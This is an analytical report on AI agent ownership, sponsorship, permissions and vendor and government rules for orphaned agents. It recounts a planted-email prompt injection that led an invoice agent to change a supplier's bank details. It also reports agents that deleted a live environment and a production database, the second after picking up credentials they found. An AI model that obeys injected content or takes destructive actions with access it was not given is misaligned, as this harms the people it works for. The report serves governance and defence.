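A group's membership can stay current without anyone editing the agent's record. If the rule is that everyone in accounts payable belongs, Dana leaves the group when she changes departments, and her replacement joins automatically. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) allows only Microsoft 365 groups and groups with this kind of automatic membership to be sponsors, so that searches for who is responsible are fast and reliable. But Dana's replacement could join the group without learning that the agent exists.

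#### An heir named in advance

If Dana names her successor early, she can pick someone who knows the work and teach them about the agent before she leaves. Microsoft's transfer task always transfers the agent to her manager, so to use her choice instead, the company would have to add a custom step to the workflow or make the change by hand.

The names also go out of date. With 25% of staff leaving or moving each year, an heir whom Dana chose two years ago has a 56% chance (0.75²) of still being in the same job. The company should contact Dana when the heir leaves, just as it would contact the heir if Dana left.

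#### Expiry unless somebody renews

Expiry can catch orphaned agents that every other check missed, because access ends even if nobody notices a problem. *Control 2.26*, the part of FSI-AgentGov that covers agent sponsorship, limits access packages (bundles of permissions) to 365 days for agents used by a team or across the firm, and requires sponsors to justify renewals. Microsoft Entra notifies sponsors when a package is about to expire. They can request an extension, which needs a new approval, or let the access lapse.

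More frequent renewals catch orphans sooner but require more decisions. With annual renewals, the company with 3,000 agents would make 3,000 decisions a year. An orphan would keep its access for six months on average, so the company would have about 19 at any time. Quarterly renewals would reduce that to about five but require 12,000 decisions a year, and people who have to make that many may start approving renewals without checking them. The company could require quarterly renewals for agents that move money and annual renewals for the rest.

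If the invoice agent's sponsor has left, the reminder may go to a closed mailbox and payments may stop on the expiry date. An agent whose work can't stop therefore needs a second person to receive the reminders and a grace period to keep running while somebody finds a new sponsor.

In May, Microsoft (2026) told customers that periodic reviews of agents were still manual but it planned to automate more of them. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* has since listed preview policies for periodic reconfirmation, minimum numbers of sponsors and grace periods. Another preview policy notifies owners after an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. An agent used only once a year, such as one that prepares the annual accounts, could therefore be disabled months before it is needed.

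#### Suspension until somebody accepts

Suspending an agent until it has a new owner is the strictest way to enforce the hard tie. The agent can't act while nobody is responsible for it, but its work stops at every handover. If people take a week on average to accept an agent, the company with 750 handovers a year will have about 14 agents suspended at any time. If the invoice agent makes 300 payments a week, a week's suspension would leave clerks with 300 extra invoices, or 25 hours of work at five minutes each.

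*Troubleshooting* gives its highest severity rating to agents that stop overnight because a sponsor has left, and a lower one to agents that still list a sponsor who left three weeks ago. This ranking is understandable, since people complain immediately when an agent stops, but it could lead companies to tolerate orphaned agents.

*Control 2.26* is inconsistent about whether to suspend agents when their sponsor leaves. Its setup instructions warn against disabling them by default and reserve suspension for when the manager declines and the firm can't find another sponsor in time. Yet for enterprise agents, the highest tier, it requires immediate suspension and a new sponsor within five business days. Agents used by a single team can keep running for up to ten business days without a new sponsor, so the agents that matter most to the business would stop first.

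A company can often restrict an agent instead of stopping it. Dana's agent could keep reading invoices and preparing payments, with a clerk approving each payment until someone accepts responsibility for the agent. Suppliers would still get their money, and a planted email could no longer trigger a payment without a human seeing it.

This won't work for an agent that has to act faster than people can, such as one that blocks suspicious logins at night. That agent needs an interim owner, perhaps whichever security manager is on call, who already knows how to stop it and has agreed to cover any gap.

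#### Checking the new owner's identity

iProov (2026) argues that giving an agent a new owner is a change of identity rather than an edit to a field, so the company should verify the new owner afresh. iProov sells checks that a real person is present, so this conclusion suits its business. The risk is real, though. Sponsors in Entra can change an agent's other sponsors, so a thief who stole one sponsor's account could add an accomplice or put the agent in the name of a colleague who never agreed. A fresh check would make this harder and give the company better evidence if someone later denied accepting the agent.

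The check might take only a few minutes, and the agent can keep running meanwhile if the previous sponsor or an interim owner stays responsible for it. But the check confirms only who accepted the agent, so the head of accounts payable could pass it without knowing that the agent can change suppliers' bank details.

For the invoice agent, the company could combine several of these remedies. A payables clerk trained by Dana would be the heir, and the head of accounts payable would be the deputy sponsor. The agent's access would need renewal every quarter, and a clerk would have to approve its payments whenever nobody had accepted responsibility for it. An agent that only searches old invoices needs much less protection. When its owner leaves, the company can switch it off and see whether anyone asks for it back.

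## Agents that hold their own permissions

Reassignment is urgent under a hard tie because the agent's right to run depends on one person's job. Jake Moshenko, chief executive of AuthZed, which sells permissions software, argued against this dependence in the technology news site The New Stack in December 2025. Moshenko's reasoning was that a company doesn't dismiss a team when its manager leaves, so an agent shouldn't lose its access when the person who deployed it leaves. On this view, Dana's invoice agent should be an independent agent, with an identity and permissions that don't depend on anyone's account, so her move to procurement wouldn't change what it can do.

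AuthZed's *Agent authorization* gives the practical reason for agents to hold their own permissions. An agent that runs as an employee, even with only some of that employee's permissions, stops working when the employee changes roles, leaves or loses access in a reorganisation. AuthZed compares this to the early days of Google, when employees ran critical systems on their own desktops and things broke when they went on holiday.

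Conventional software has the same problem. In Jenkins' *Allow GitHub App login rather than personal access token*, a user of Jenkins, a program that builds and tests code, complains that its link to the code-hosting site GitHub breaks whenever the person whose token it uses leaves the company, and that staff take a while to work out why each time. For long-lived connections, GitHub recommends a "GitHub App", which doesn't depend on any user's account and stays installed after the person who installed it leaves.

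### Why an agent shouldn't inherit its creator's access

The other main argument for independent agents, which applies even if nobody ever leaves, is that an agent built for one job doesn't need all of its creator's permissions. AuthZed's example is a chief executive who asks an agent to draft an analysis of competitors. The chief executive can also dismiss employees and approve wire transfers, and so can an agent that runs under the same login.

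SC Media's *Why AI agents need their own identity* describes how Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, had a minor bug to fix in a live system in December 2025. Kiro deleted and recreated the whole environment, which caused 13 hours of downtime. Amazon said someone had misconfigured the access controls. Kiro was running with the permissions of the engineer who deployed it, which were broader than usual.

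The theft at Dana's company worked in a similar way. A planted email led the agent to replace a supplier's bank details, which it could do because it had Dana's permissions. If it had held only the permissions it needed for its job of matching, recording and paying invoices, the change would have failed and the €1,840 would have gone to the right account.

But this is an argument for narrow permissions, which a company can set without making the agent independent. In its demonstration, Red Hat gives an agent only the access that both the agent and its user have. Separate identities often have more permissions than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

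Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) explains how agents end up with excess permissions. A team gives an agent read-only access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants it broader access than intended. People rarely correct this. An agent that borrows Dana's access loses some of it when she moves, but an independent agent keeps its excess permissions until somebody removes them.

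A separate identity also can't stop an agent from using credentials it finds. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies, in nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials didn't match, so it found a token with enough permissions and used it.

### The invoice agent's own grant

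To make an agent independent, a company adds it to the permission system as a subject, meaning something that can hold access in its own right. OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals*, a guide to an open-source permission system, shows how. OpenFGA stores each grant as a short record of who has which relation to which object. A grant for the invoice agent might look like this:

```
user: agent:invoice-agent
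relation: small_payer
object: ledger:suppliers
condition:
  name: under_limit
  context:
    limit: 2000
```

"User" is OpenFGA's label for whoever receives the access, and the prefix "agent:" shows that this one isn't a person. The company separately defines what a "small_payer" may do, in this case make payments below the limit from the supplier ledger. When the agent tries to pay €1,840, the accounting system checks with OpenFGA, which allows the payment. OpenFGA would deny a payment of €2,400, and it would also deny a change to a supplier's bank details, because no grant allows that.

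The record doesn't name Dana, so nobody has to edit it when she moves. If the agent misbehaves, an administrator can delete the grant without affecting Dana or the clerks. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* lists this as a feature of a well-designed agent, which a company can revoke "independently of the user it serves".

In *Policy Engines for AI Agents*, Moshenko (2026) expects companies to add agents to groups and teams, as they do with people. This saves work but can bring back excess access. If the invoice agent joined the accounts payable group, it would receive any permissions the company later granted to that group. OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* describes the opposite approach, in which an agent starts with no permissions and receives only what each task needs. The invoice agent could get permission to pay one invoice and lose that permission afterwards,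 but the company would need a rule for issuing 300 such grants a week.

An agent can have its own identity without being independent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that agents should have distinct identities but "must function only with a user delegation". Every action must then pass two checks, one on the agent and one on the authority a user has given it. Under that rule, the invoice agent would have its own name in the logs but would still stop working when Dana lost her access.

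The grant also doesn't record who answers for the agent. The company could add a separate record naming the accounts payable team as the agent's sponsor. If the accounting system doesn't check that record when it approves payments, the agent will keep paying even if the team is gone. If the system requires a current sponsor, the company has recreated the hard tie, with a team in place of a person.

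### How far the manager analogy goes

Moshenko's analogy fits only once the company has granted access directly to the agent. A team keeps its access when its manager leaves because that access came from the company that hired its members, not from the manager. Dana's original agent was more like a contractor whom she let into the building every morning with her own badge. The company would have no reason to keep admitting the contractor after she moved.

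But a team whose manager leaves also gets a new manager, and someone usually fills in until then. The analogy supports letting permissions outlast a manager, but not leaving an agent with nobody in charge.

Employees can also manage on their own for a while. A clerk who doubts a supplier's new bank details can refuse to pay and call the finance director, and she has to answer for her own conduct. A team without a manager still has people who can explain what they did and put it right, whereas an agent without a responsible human has nobody to do that.

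AuthZed suggests a better comparison when it advises companies to "treat agents like interns", who need guidance, frequent check-ins and limits on the damage they can do. An intern whose supervisor leaves needs a new supervisor immediately. AuthZed also says that giving an agent its own identity lets a company make "a team or a manager" accountable for it. Auth0 says the agent's directory entry should "ideally" record who is accountable for its behaviour.

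### Does anyone defend agents with nobody responsible?

Some people propose that AI agents hold their own permissions, but they mostly have in mind self-sovereign agents, which would earn money, pay for their own computing and run where no single company could switch them off. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports that a developer called Sigil claimed to have created the first AI that could cover its own costs, improve itself and copy itself with no human involved. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that this was wrong. He argued that the longer human feedback takes to reach an AI, the greater the risk that it pursues the wrong goals.

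EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* argues that an agent could own an online business by holding title to its domain, code and customer accounts. EigenCloud has a commercial interest in the idea. An AI agent has no legal personhood, so at present it can at most control the passwords and keys.

The policy writer Dean W. Ball makes a more careful argument in Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay that the Foundation for American Innovation also published in September 2026. He calls ownerless agents inevitable, though not good, and thinks a complete ban would shut law-abiding ones out of legitimate work and push them towards crime. He would give every agent a permanent identifier and, in many cases, require a link to a human user. Agents without a human could still trade, but criminal ones would go on a blacklist and lose access to their assets. Ball would also consider barring ownerless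 agents from buying real estate or operating machinery.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* makes a related case for legal rights, mainly that humans would be safer if AIs could pursue their goals lawfully and so had less reason to steal or rebel. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that a rule requiring a human owner fails when an AI has no sponsor, so the AI itself may need some legal status. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Under its proposal, nobody could register an agent that acts only for itself, and an agent that lost its principal would lose its authority once its credential expired or it failed to check in.

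Ball's proposal depends partly on agents having assets to lose and changing their behaviour to protect them. The invoice agent has no money of its own, and Dana's company can switch it off at any time. Even if these arguments are right about self-sovereign agents, they are no reason for the company to leave the invoice agent without a responsible party.

### Teams, roles and departments

A company can avoid depending on one person by making a group responsible. Software companies have done this for years with code and databases. Valluri (2024) says in *Pursuit of Universal Ownership*, a talk about LinkedIn's system, "Individuals should not be owners!" LinkedIn assigns its technical assets to groups called Crews. According to Valluri, people are more likely to change teams than companies, so the system uses personnel records to keep up with their moves. Yelp (2021) also records teams as the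 owners of its code and looks up their members in its HR software.

LinkedIn still records an individual for each Crew, called the "Manager of Responsibility". By 2024 the system covered more than 100,000 assets, and LinkedIn credited it with saving over 15,000 support tickets. These figures suggest that it made owners easier to find, but they don't show whether owners took better care of their assets.

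A team is much more likely than an individual to outlast staff changes. If 25% of staff leave or change jobs each year, a single owner has a 58% chance of being gone after three years. The chance that all five members of a team are gone is

(1 − 0.75³)⁵ ≈ 6%

if their moves are unrelated. This helps only if all five understand the agent. If Dana is the only one who does, there is still a 58% chance that after three years nobody on the team will.

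However, each member may assume that somebody else is watching, as happened in the teams of AI agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied. Suppose a single owner answers 90% of the invoice agent's alerts. A team of five does equally well if each member independently answers 37% of them, because the chance that all five ignore an alert is 0.63⁵ ≈ 10%. If each member answers only 20%, expecting the others to handle the rest, the team misses about a third of the alerts.

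There is less evidence about how this works among human owners. In *Ownership at Large*, Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020) describe a system at Facebook that recommends owners for software and data. They note that its recommendations are hard to act on when several candidates are about equally suitable, but they don't measure whether assets with several owners are neglected more.

Facebook also uses a simple remedy, the on-call rotation, in which group members take turns on duty. Ahlgren and colleagues name rotations and individuals as the two most important kinds of owner in practice. The accounts payable team could be responsible for the invoice agent, while one clerk each week handles its alerts and has the power to stop it.

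Assigning responsibility to a role, such as head of accounts payable, avoids the confusion because only one person holds the role at a time, and a new head would take over the agent along with the job. But the post may be vacant for months or disappear in a reorganisation, and a new head may not realise that the agent comes with the job. A department usually lasts longer than a role or a team but is the vaguest choice. A warning sent to "Finance" could land in a mailbox shared by forty people, none of whom is required to answer it.

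None of these choices keeps the record accurate indefinitely. At Facebook, a group of about 100,000 scheduled data jobs had roughly 10,000 changes of owner in four months, partly because of a campaign to clean up the records. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for inferring owners from tickets, code history and logs instead. In a test on 100 cloud resources at one organisation, the system found 92% of the verified owners, weighted by how closely each was connected to the resource, compared with 55% for a general-purpose AI agent.

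The same approach could help a company find out who on a team knows an agent best, but it wouldn't show whether that person has agreed to be responsible for it. Gilat and colleagues never count a software account as an owner. If an automated process created something, their system looks for the people behind that process.

### Which agents suit looser ties

The main benefit of looser ties is continuity. The company with 750 handovers a year could make each one without interrupting the agent's work. Looser ties also give the agent more autonomy. It can work overnight, take requests from several departments, and do jobs that no single employee's permissions would cover, such as comparing purchase orders, deliveries and payments held by three departments.

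But an agent with its own permissions doesn't break when an employee leaves, as one on that employee's account would, so the company loses that warning and needs another safeguard. For example, the agent's permissions could expire automatically, as in Auth0's sample permission model, with only the responsible team able to renew them.

AuthZed accepts that no arrangement is best for everything. It considers borrowing a person's login the easiest option and a separate identity with narrow permissions the most secure. For accountability, it prefers an agent that uses a limited part of one person's permissions, although its chief executive argues for independence for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance also says that the right kind of identity depends on the agent.

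| Kind of agent | Whose permissions it should use | Who should answer for it | What happens when that person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant on an employee's laptop | The employee's | The employee | It stops, and few others notice |
| Assistant on company servers that works for one employee | A limited part of the employee's | The employee | It stops, and a successor can set up another |
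| Agent that does one short task | Only what the task needs | Whoever started the task | The task has probably finished |
| Agent that a whole department relies on | Its own | A team, with one person on duty | It keeps running, and the team is still responsible |

An agent can move from one row to another without anyone deciding it should. Dana built hers to save herself typing, and within a year the company's suppliers depended on it to get paid. Once other people would complain if an agent stopped, the company should give it its own permissions and make a team responsible for it, preferably while the person who built it is still there to explain how it works.

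## What vendors require

To move the invoice agent off Dana's account, her company has to create an identity for it in a vendor's product. The vendor can refuse to create that identity until the company names a responsible human. Many vendors say every agent should have a responsible human, but few require the company to name one before they create the identity.

Four details show what a product enforces: whether the company must name a human before the agent can run, whether it can name a group or a piece of software instead, what the named party is allowed to do, and what happens if nobody makes a choice. Technical documentation is usually a better source for these details than sales pages, because administrators follow it field by field and notice errors.

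The answers apply only to agents that have their own identity or that somebody has registered. None of these rules would have covered the first version of Dana's agent, which ran under her login.

### Microsoft's sponsor rule

In its Entra directory, Microsoft requires at least one sponsor, who is accountable for the agent, whenever someone creates an agent identity or an agent blueprint (a template for making many similar agents). Technical owners and managers are optional in both cases, so a company can create an agent that nobody maintains.

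If Dana creates the agent while signed in and doesn't choose a sponsor, Entra makes her the sponsor. If she chooses the head of accounts payable, Entra doesn't add Dana as well. When a program creates an agent with no user signed in, it has to specify at least one person or group as the sponsor.

Microsoft doesn't automatically make someone with an agent administrator role the sponsor of the agents they create. This keeps administrators from becoming responsible for every agent they set up for colleagues. Each agent still needs a sponsor, so an administrator who creates an agent for a colleague should have to choose its sponsor.

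These defaults prevent an empty sponsor field, but they can satisfy the rule without anyone choosing a sponsor. Dana would become the sponsor because she clicked the button, which is roughly how she became responsible for the original agent. The problem can be worse when a program creates the agents. If a developer writes one manager's name into the program, every agent it creates will list that manager, who may not know about any of them. Microsoft's creation rules don't include a step where the sponsor agrees to the role.

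#### Groups, guests and exemptions

A sponsor can be a person or a group, but not software. Every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights. A technical owner can be software, but not a group.

Guests, meaning outsiders with an account in the company's directory, can also be sponsors. A consultant who built the agent could therefore be its only sponsor, and the HR system might have no record of when the consultant's contract ended.

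The only groups Microsoft accepts as new sponsors are Microsoft 365 groups and groups with automatic membership. This excludes ordinary security groups with hand-picked members and groups that can hold administrator roles. Microsoft has rejected the excluded types since May but let existing sponsors continue, so two agents in the same company may be subject to different rules. It planned to support more group types later in the year.

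Automatic membership can also take effect slowly. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* says the system can take up to 24 hours to recognise someone's rights as a sponsor after their details change. If Dana's replacement joins accounts payable on Monday morning and the agent starts paying a thief at noon, she may be unable to stop it until Tuesday.

Microsoft makes two formal exemptions. The first is for a blueprint principal, which represents a template inside one company's directory and lets the template create agents there. This exemption has limited effect, because each agent created this way still needs a sponsor.

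The second exemption is for the user account that some agents have in addition to their agent identity, so they can use services designed for people, such as Teams. That account can have up to five sponsors but doesn't need any, and its sponsors can't change it. Microsoft recommends treating the agent identity's sponsor as the party mainly responsible.

A larger gap is that some agents have no Entra agent identity. In a notice reproduced by Entra Diff, Microsoft said that in September 2026 it began automatically migrating agents that lacked one and were built in Copilot Studio, its agent-building product. Until an agent migrates, its company has not had to name a sponsor for it, because that requirement applies when an identity is created. After the migration, the company should check who the sponsor is, since the person who built the agent may have left.

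The rule also applies only when an agent is created. Microsoft's instructions for removing a sponsor don't mention any check that another sponsor remains. Microsoft's optional preview policy for a minimum number of sponsors would be largely unnecessary if Entra already prevented an agent from losing its last one.

#### What a sponsor may do

For much of 2026, Microsoft's documentation contradicted itself about sponsors' powers. In May, one paragraph of its page on the subject limited sponsors to enabling and disabling agents, but a table further down allowed them to delete agents and change their sponsors. A later version of the paragraph included all of these powers. Entra Diff records that the correction of 4 September removed the power to enable agents and ruled out restoring deleted ones. *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) shows a matching correction to the instructions for sponsors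 on the same day.

Under the current rules, a sponsor can disable an agent or "soft-delete" it (delete it reversibly), but can't delete it permanently. Only a technical owner or an administrator can restore a soft-deleted agent. Sponsors can also request access for the agent and change its other sponsors, but they can't edit its settings or credentials.

This arrangement makes sense for an agent that handles money. The head of accounts payable can stop it as soon as she is worried, and somebody with technical knowledge has to look at it before it starts again. A disabled agent can't get new tokens, but tokens it already has may work until they expire.

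Microsoft's page on adding and removing sponsors says only an administrator or technical owner can do this, but its page on sponsors' powers says sponsors can too. A company that expects sponsors to hand over their own agents should try it with a test agent first.

### Okta's optional owner

Okta, one of Microsoft's competitors, describes a similar rule but doesn't appear to enforce it. According to Okta's product overview, *Manage AI agents*, "Each agent is assigned to a human owner", who certifies what the agent is for, approves the access it needs and oversees its compliance.

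Okta's *Add AI agents manually*, which gives the registration steps, marks owners as optional. An administrator can choose up to five individuals, or a group with at least two members, as owners. Okta recommends at least two owners so that the agent always has one. Okta's *Add and register AI agents* lists owners among the details a company can add after registration.

The registration page is better evidence of how the product works now because it covers a login method that Okta released in September 2026. The overview describes the early-access version from before the product's general release in April.

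In March, however, a customer using the early version, posting as OktaT.64430 (2026) in *Unable to add owners for Okta AI Agents*, reported that they couldn't activate agents without an owner and that every attempt to add one failed. The Okta employee who replied did not confirm that an owner was necessary. Okta may have enforced the rule early on and then relaxed it, or the customer may have misunderstood why activation failed.

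The two-member minimum stops a company from choosing a one-person group. Microsoft restricts the type of group but sets no minimum size. Neither approach guarantees that a group will still have suitable members a year later.

Okta is less clear about what an owner may do. It calls owners "admins" on the registration page, and in its developer documentation it defines an owner as a user or group with administrative control. But in the overview it leaves the technical setup to senior administrators, and the employee who answered the customer found no requirement that an owner hold an administrator role. The head of accounts payable might therefore be responsible for overseeing the agent but unable to stop it.

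A company can avoid this by also giving her the agent administrator role that Okta (2026) introduced in June, although that role covers all the company's agents. In December, Okta added a faster way to shut off agents. Deactivating an agent that reaches its tools through Okta's gateway now usually cuts off that route within seconds.

Since June, a company has also been able to set up a workflow that assigns an owner whenever somebody registers an agent. That would close most of the gap for companies that build the workflow. At other companies, agents have no owner by default.

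### AWS and Google identify the agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud rent out the computers that many agents run on. Their products focus more on identifying which agent is calling and what it may access than on who is responsible for it.

AWS requires only a name to create an agent identity with *CreateWorkloadIdentity*. A company can also add up to 50 tags, and AWS gives "owner" as an example of what a tag might record. Tags are free text, so an "owner" tag could contain a person's name, a department or a placeholder such as "to be confirmed".

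Often nobody fills in even that short form. When a company deploys an agent on AWS's agent service, AWS creates the identity automatically. An agent that isn't acting for a user can then request an access token, and the request contains only the agent's name, according to AWS's *GetWorkloadAccessToken*. Dana's agent could log in this way every morning without the company recording a responsible human.

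AWS also sells a central catalogue called Agent Registry, which left preview in August. AWS (2026) says the registry can automatically detect agents on the company's agent service across a whole organisation, which helps find shadow agents that no inventory lists. With the general release, AWS added two required fields to each record, which are a unique name and a type, such as "agent", according to its *Comprehensive registry migration guide*. The only other requirement in AWS's command reference is to specify the registry that will hold the record.

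By default, somebody has to approve a record before colleagues can find it in the catalogue, though a company can have all records approved automatically. The approver looks at the record once and doesn't become responsible for the agent. Approval also seems to control whether people can find the agent, not whether it can run.

AWS lets companies use tags on registry records to control access, so a company might write its own rule based on an "owner" tag. It would then have to check that the tag named a real person who still worked there.

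Google is stricter about permissions. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* explains that each agent gets a unique, cryptographically protected ID, and that Google blocks all the agent's connections until a policy allows them. Companies can also write rules in plain language about how an agent may use its tools. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* that the identity and registry features became generally available in July.

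Google's six recommended steps for setting up this system don't include naming a responsible human. The steps are to create the identities, register the tools and services agents may use, set access policies, add content filters, add rules on tool use, and send the agents' traffic through a gateway.

Google's controls could have prevented the theft at Dana's company by stopping the agent from changing bank details. But the finance director would still have had no specific person to call about other problems, such as an agent paying the same invoice twice.

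### Products that add an owner afterwards

Other vendors sell software that sits on top of these platforms and tracks who or what has access to a company's systems. Two of them, SailPoint and Saviynt, emphasize ownership more than the cloud companies do.

SailPoint comes closest to requiring one individual owner. Its *Managing AI Agents* tells administrators who create an agent record by hand to select a "primary owner", and doesn't mark the field as optional. They can also add up to ten backup owners, and every owner must be human.

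In SailPoint's system, if the primary owner's account becomes inactive, the first active person on the backup list takes over. If there are no backups, the agent passes to the owner's manager, as in Microsoft's workflow. If the owner has neither backups nor a manager, the agent has no primary owner until someone adds one manually.

A SailPoint record is also separate from the agent it describes, which may run on another company's platform. Administrators can import information about existing agents and assign owners later, when an agent may already have been running for months. So even SailPoint requires an owner only when someone creates a record by hand, and an agent can run without an owner.

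SailPoint calls the primary owner "responsible" for the agent but lists no powers that come with the title. Its instructions for updating and deleting agents are for people with access to the administration menu. Deleting an agent there removes it from SailPoint, but the customer still has to shut it down wherever it runs.

Saviynt makes the strongest claim of any vendor here. Announcing its add-on for Google's agent registry, Saviynt says it denies access to unregistered or ungoverned agents, so that those "without a clear owner and defined purpose" never reach a company's systems. The add-on supplies verified information about each agent's ownership, purpose and status for access decisions.

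If this works as described, it is closer to a hard tie than Microsoft's rule. Microsoft checks for a sponsor when someone creates the agent, whereas a check at the time of access could also stop an agent that lost its owner later. Dana's agent might stop working the morning after she left, as it would under the *Provable Authority* proposal.

But Saviynt's claim comes from sales material, so it is weaker evidence than a set of instructions. If a "clear owner" means a name that was correct last year, the agent would pass the check long after Dana had moved to procurement. And the add-on can block an agent only where the company's systems use the information it provides to decide on access.

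### Six vendors compared

| Vendor | Must the company name someone before the agent runs? | Who can it name? | What may that party do? | What is the default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, when it creates the agent identity | People or certain groups, but not software | Disable or soft-delete the agent, change its sponsors, request access | The signed-in creator becomes the sponsor |
| Okta | No, according to the current instructions | Up to five people, or a group of at least two | Certify the agent's use and approve its access; power to stop it is unclear | No owner |
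| SailPoint | Only to create a record by hand, not to run the agent | One person, with up to ten backups | No listed powers | Imported agents can wait for an owner |
| Saviynt | Yes, according to its sales material | A "clear owner" | Unclear | No access for ungoverned agents |
| AWS | No | Anyone or anything, in an optional text tag | Nothing, unless the company adds its own rules | An identity with no owner |
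| Google Cloud | Not in the recommended setup | Not part of that setup | Administrators control access through policies | An identity with no access until a policy grants it |

Of these vendors, only Microsoft documents a required sponsor for the identity an agent uses to log in. This requirement does not always tie the agent to a particular person, because a group can be the sponsor and the agent can keep its access after the sponsor leaves.

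The vendors agree more about the need for backups, evidently because they expect sole owners to leave. Microsoft allows up to 100 sponsors, Okta recommends at least two owners, and SailPoint recommends backup owners to reduce the number of unmanaged agents.

Microsoft, Okta and SailPoint all let someone name another person as an agent's owner. None of their instructions for doing so require that person to accept, or include a check that the person understands the agent or has time for it. A company could therefore meet every vendor's requirements and still have an owner who never agreed to the role, doesn't understand the agent or has no time for it.

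### Where the stated policy is stricter than the product

Microsoft publicly states a simpler rule than the one it enforces. In *Surfing the AI Wave*, Simons (2025), who then led Microsoft's identity business, wrote that "Every agent needs a human sponsor." Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* likewise defines a sponsor as "a human user" and says one is required, but it also says a group can fill the role.

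Microsoft's governance overview makes sponsors sound optional by saying that they "can be assigned" after an agent is created. The detailed rules require a sponsor at creation, so the overview probably refers to later changes.

Simons also expected companies to have "thousands, maybe millions" of agents, too many for anyone to oversee by hand. That is hard to reconcile with giving each agent a human sponsor. If a company with 1,000 staff had a million agents, each employee would sponsor 1,000 of them. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes every four weeks would take an employee 62.5 hours a week.

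Blueprints offer a partial solution. Agents made from the same blueprint inherit its settings, and disabling the blueprint shuts them all down. A company with many agents could ask one person to understand and answer for each blueprint, and use automatic checks to find agents that behave differently from the rest. The sponsor named on each agent would then matter much less than the one named on the blueprint.

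The gap between what the vendor says and what it requires is wider at Okta. Okta's *Give every AI agent an identity*, a sales page, describes registration as "assigning explicit human ownership", although administrators can leave the owner field empty. SC Media quotes an Okta speaker, Swanson, who compared an agent's owner to a dog's owner and said that responsibility "has to be with a person, a human being", which would rule out a group owner as well as an empty field.

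Similarly, a post about AWS's Agent Registry, reproduced in HKU SPACE's *Manage agents, tools and skills at scale with AWS Agent Registry*, says that in a large company each registered agent "needs an owner", but AWS then released the registry without a required owner field.

These statements may be sincere advice about what customers should do, but a buyer could mistake them for descriptions of the product. If the finance director believes that the software blocks agents without human owners, nobody at the company will look for such agents.

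### What each vendor has to gain

The cloud companies earn money when agents run, so they have a reason to keep agents quick to create. Requiring an owner would slow down every developer and would be awkward for software that starts thousands of agents a day. There is also a reasonable technical case against the requirement, since an agent that runs for ten seconds hardly needs its own owner, but that case is much weaker for an agent that pays bills every morning.

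Vendors that sell oversight benefit when ownership looks like an unsolved problem, and the cloud companies have left an ownership problem for them to solve. Saviynt sells ownership checks for agents in Google's registry. Biometric Update's *Okta pushes vendor-neutral identity governance for AI agents* describes a similar product from Okta, which imports agents from AWS's agent service into a registry that ties each one to a human owner.

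Okta also has a financial interest in the number of agents. When it announced the product, Okta (2025) said it would charge per "workload principal", which appears to mean an identity for software. It also offers existing customers a basic login service for agents at no extra cost. When promoting that service, Okta warns of agents with "no owner, no policy, and no audit trail" and calls its paid product critical for companies that want to expand.

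Okta talks about human owners but doesn't require them, which may be partly because a requirement would make large imports much slower. Okta can now import agents from many rival platforms, and a company importing 500 at once would have to choose an owner for each. Because the field is optional, the company can register all 500 immediately and leave the difficult decisions for later. This is only a guess, as Okta hasn't given this as its reason.

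Microsoft both hosts agents and sells the tools to govern them. Its sponsor rule creates a record that goes out of date whenever people leave or change jobs, and the workflow templates for updating that record require an Agent 365 licence. Microsoft would therefore benefit from the rule even if it had introduced it purely for safety.

A commercial motive doesn't make any of these positions wrong. Much of AuthZed's case for agents with their own permissions is sound, though it also suits what AuthZed sells. A company can test a vendor's rule instead of relying on the vendor's description. It could try to create a test agent with no owner, remove the only owner from a second, and disable the account of a third agent's owner. If any of the three can still log in the next morning, the company will have to enforce that part of the rule itself.

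## Government rules and public registers of agents

A sponsor's name in Microsoft's directory can help the finance director at Dana's company, but not the supplier who never received the €1,840, because outsiders can't see it. Governments therefore face two separate questions: whether an organisation must know who answers for its agents, and whether the state or the public must be able to find out.

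A company can satisfy one requirement and fail the other. Dana's employer might keep perfect records that nobody outside the company can read, or a public register might correctly list the invoice agent under the company's name when nobody there looks after it. Singapore, the United States and the European Union have mostly worked on what organisations know about their own agents, while China and Estonia have designed registers that would let the authorities trace an agent to its owner.

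### Singapore accepts a department

IMDA's voluntary framework for Singapore recommends a unique identity for each agent, partly so that a company can establish who is accountable for it. The version of 20 May 2026 allows that identity to be linked to a department or a supervising agent instead of a person.

Listing the accounts payable department instead of Dana would avoid a handover when Dana moves, but a handover is also when somebody checks whether the next person understands the agent. With a department listed, the last clerk who understands the agent could leave without anyone having to check whether a remaining clerk does.

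Naming a supervising agent is riskier. Suppose the invoice agent and 19 others answer to a coordinating agent, which answers to Dana. If she leaves and nobody replaces her, all 21 are orphaned. A search for departed owners would find only the coordinating agent, because the other 20 records list a supervisor that is still running. The company would have to check that each agent's chain of supervisors ends with a person or department that can still answer for the agent. IMDA doesn't spell out this check.

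IMDA advises, as a rule of thumb, that a person shouldn't give an agent more access than she has herself. This raises a similar problem when her own access changes. Dana could approve payments when she built the agent, but a year later she can't. IMDA also allows a company to base an agent's permissions on its role, which would keep the payments going. Somebody who still has authority over payments should then approve that role.

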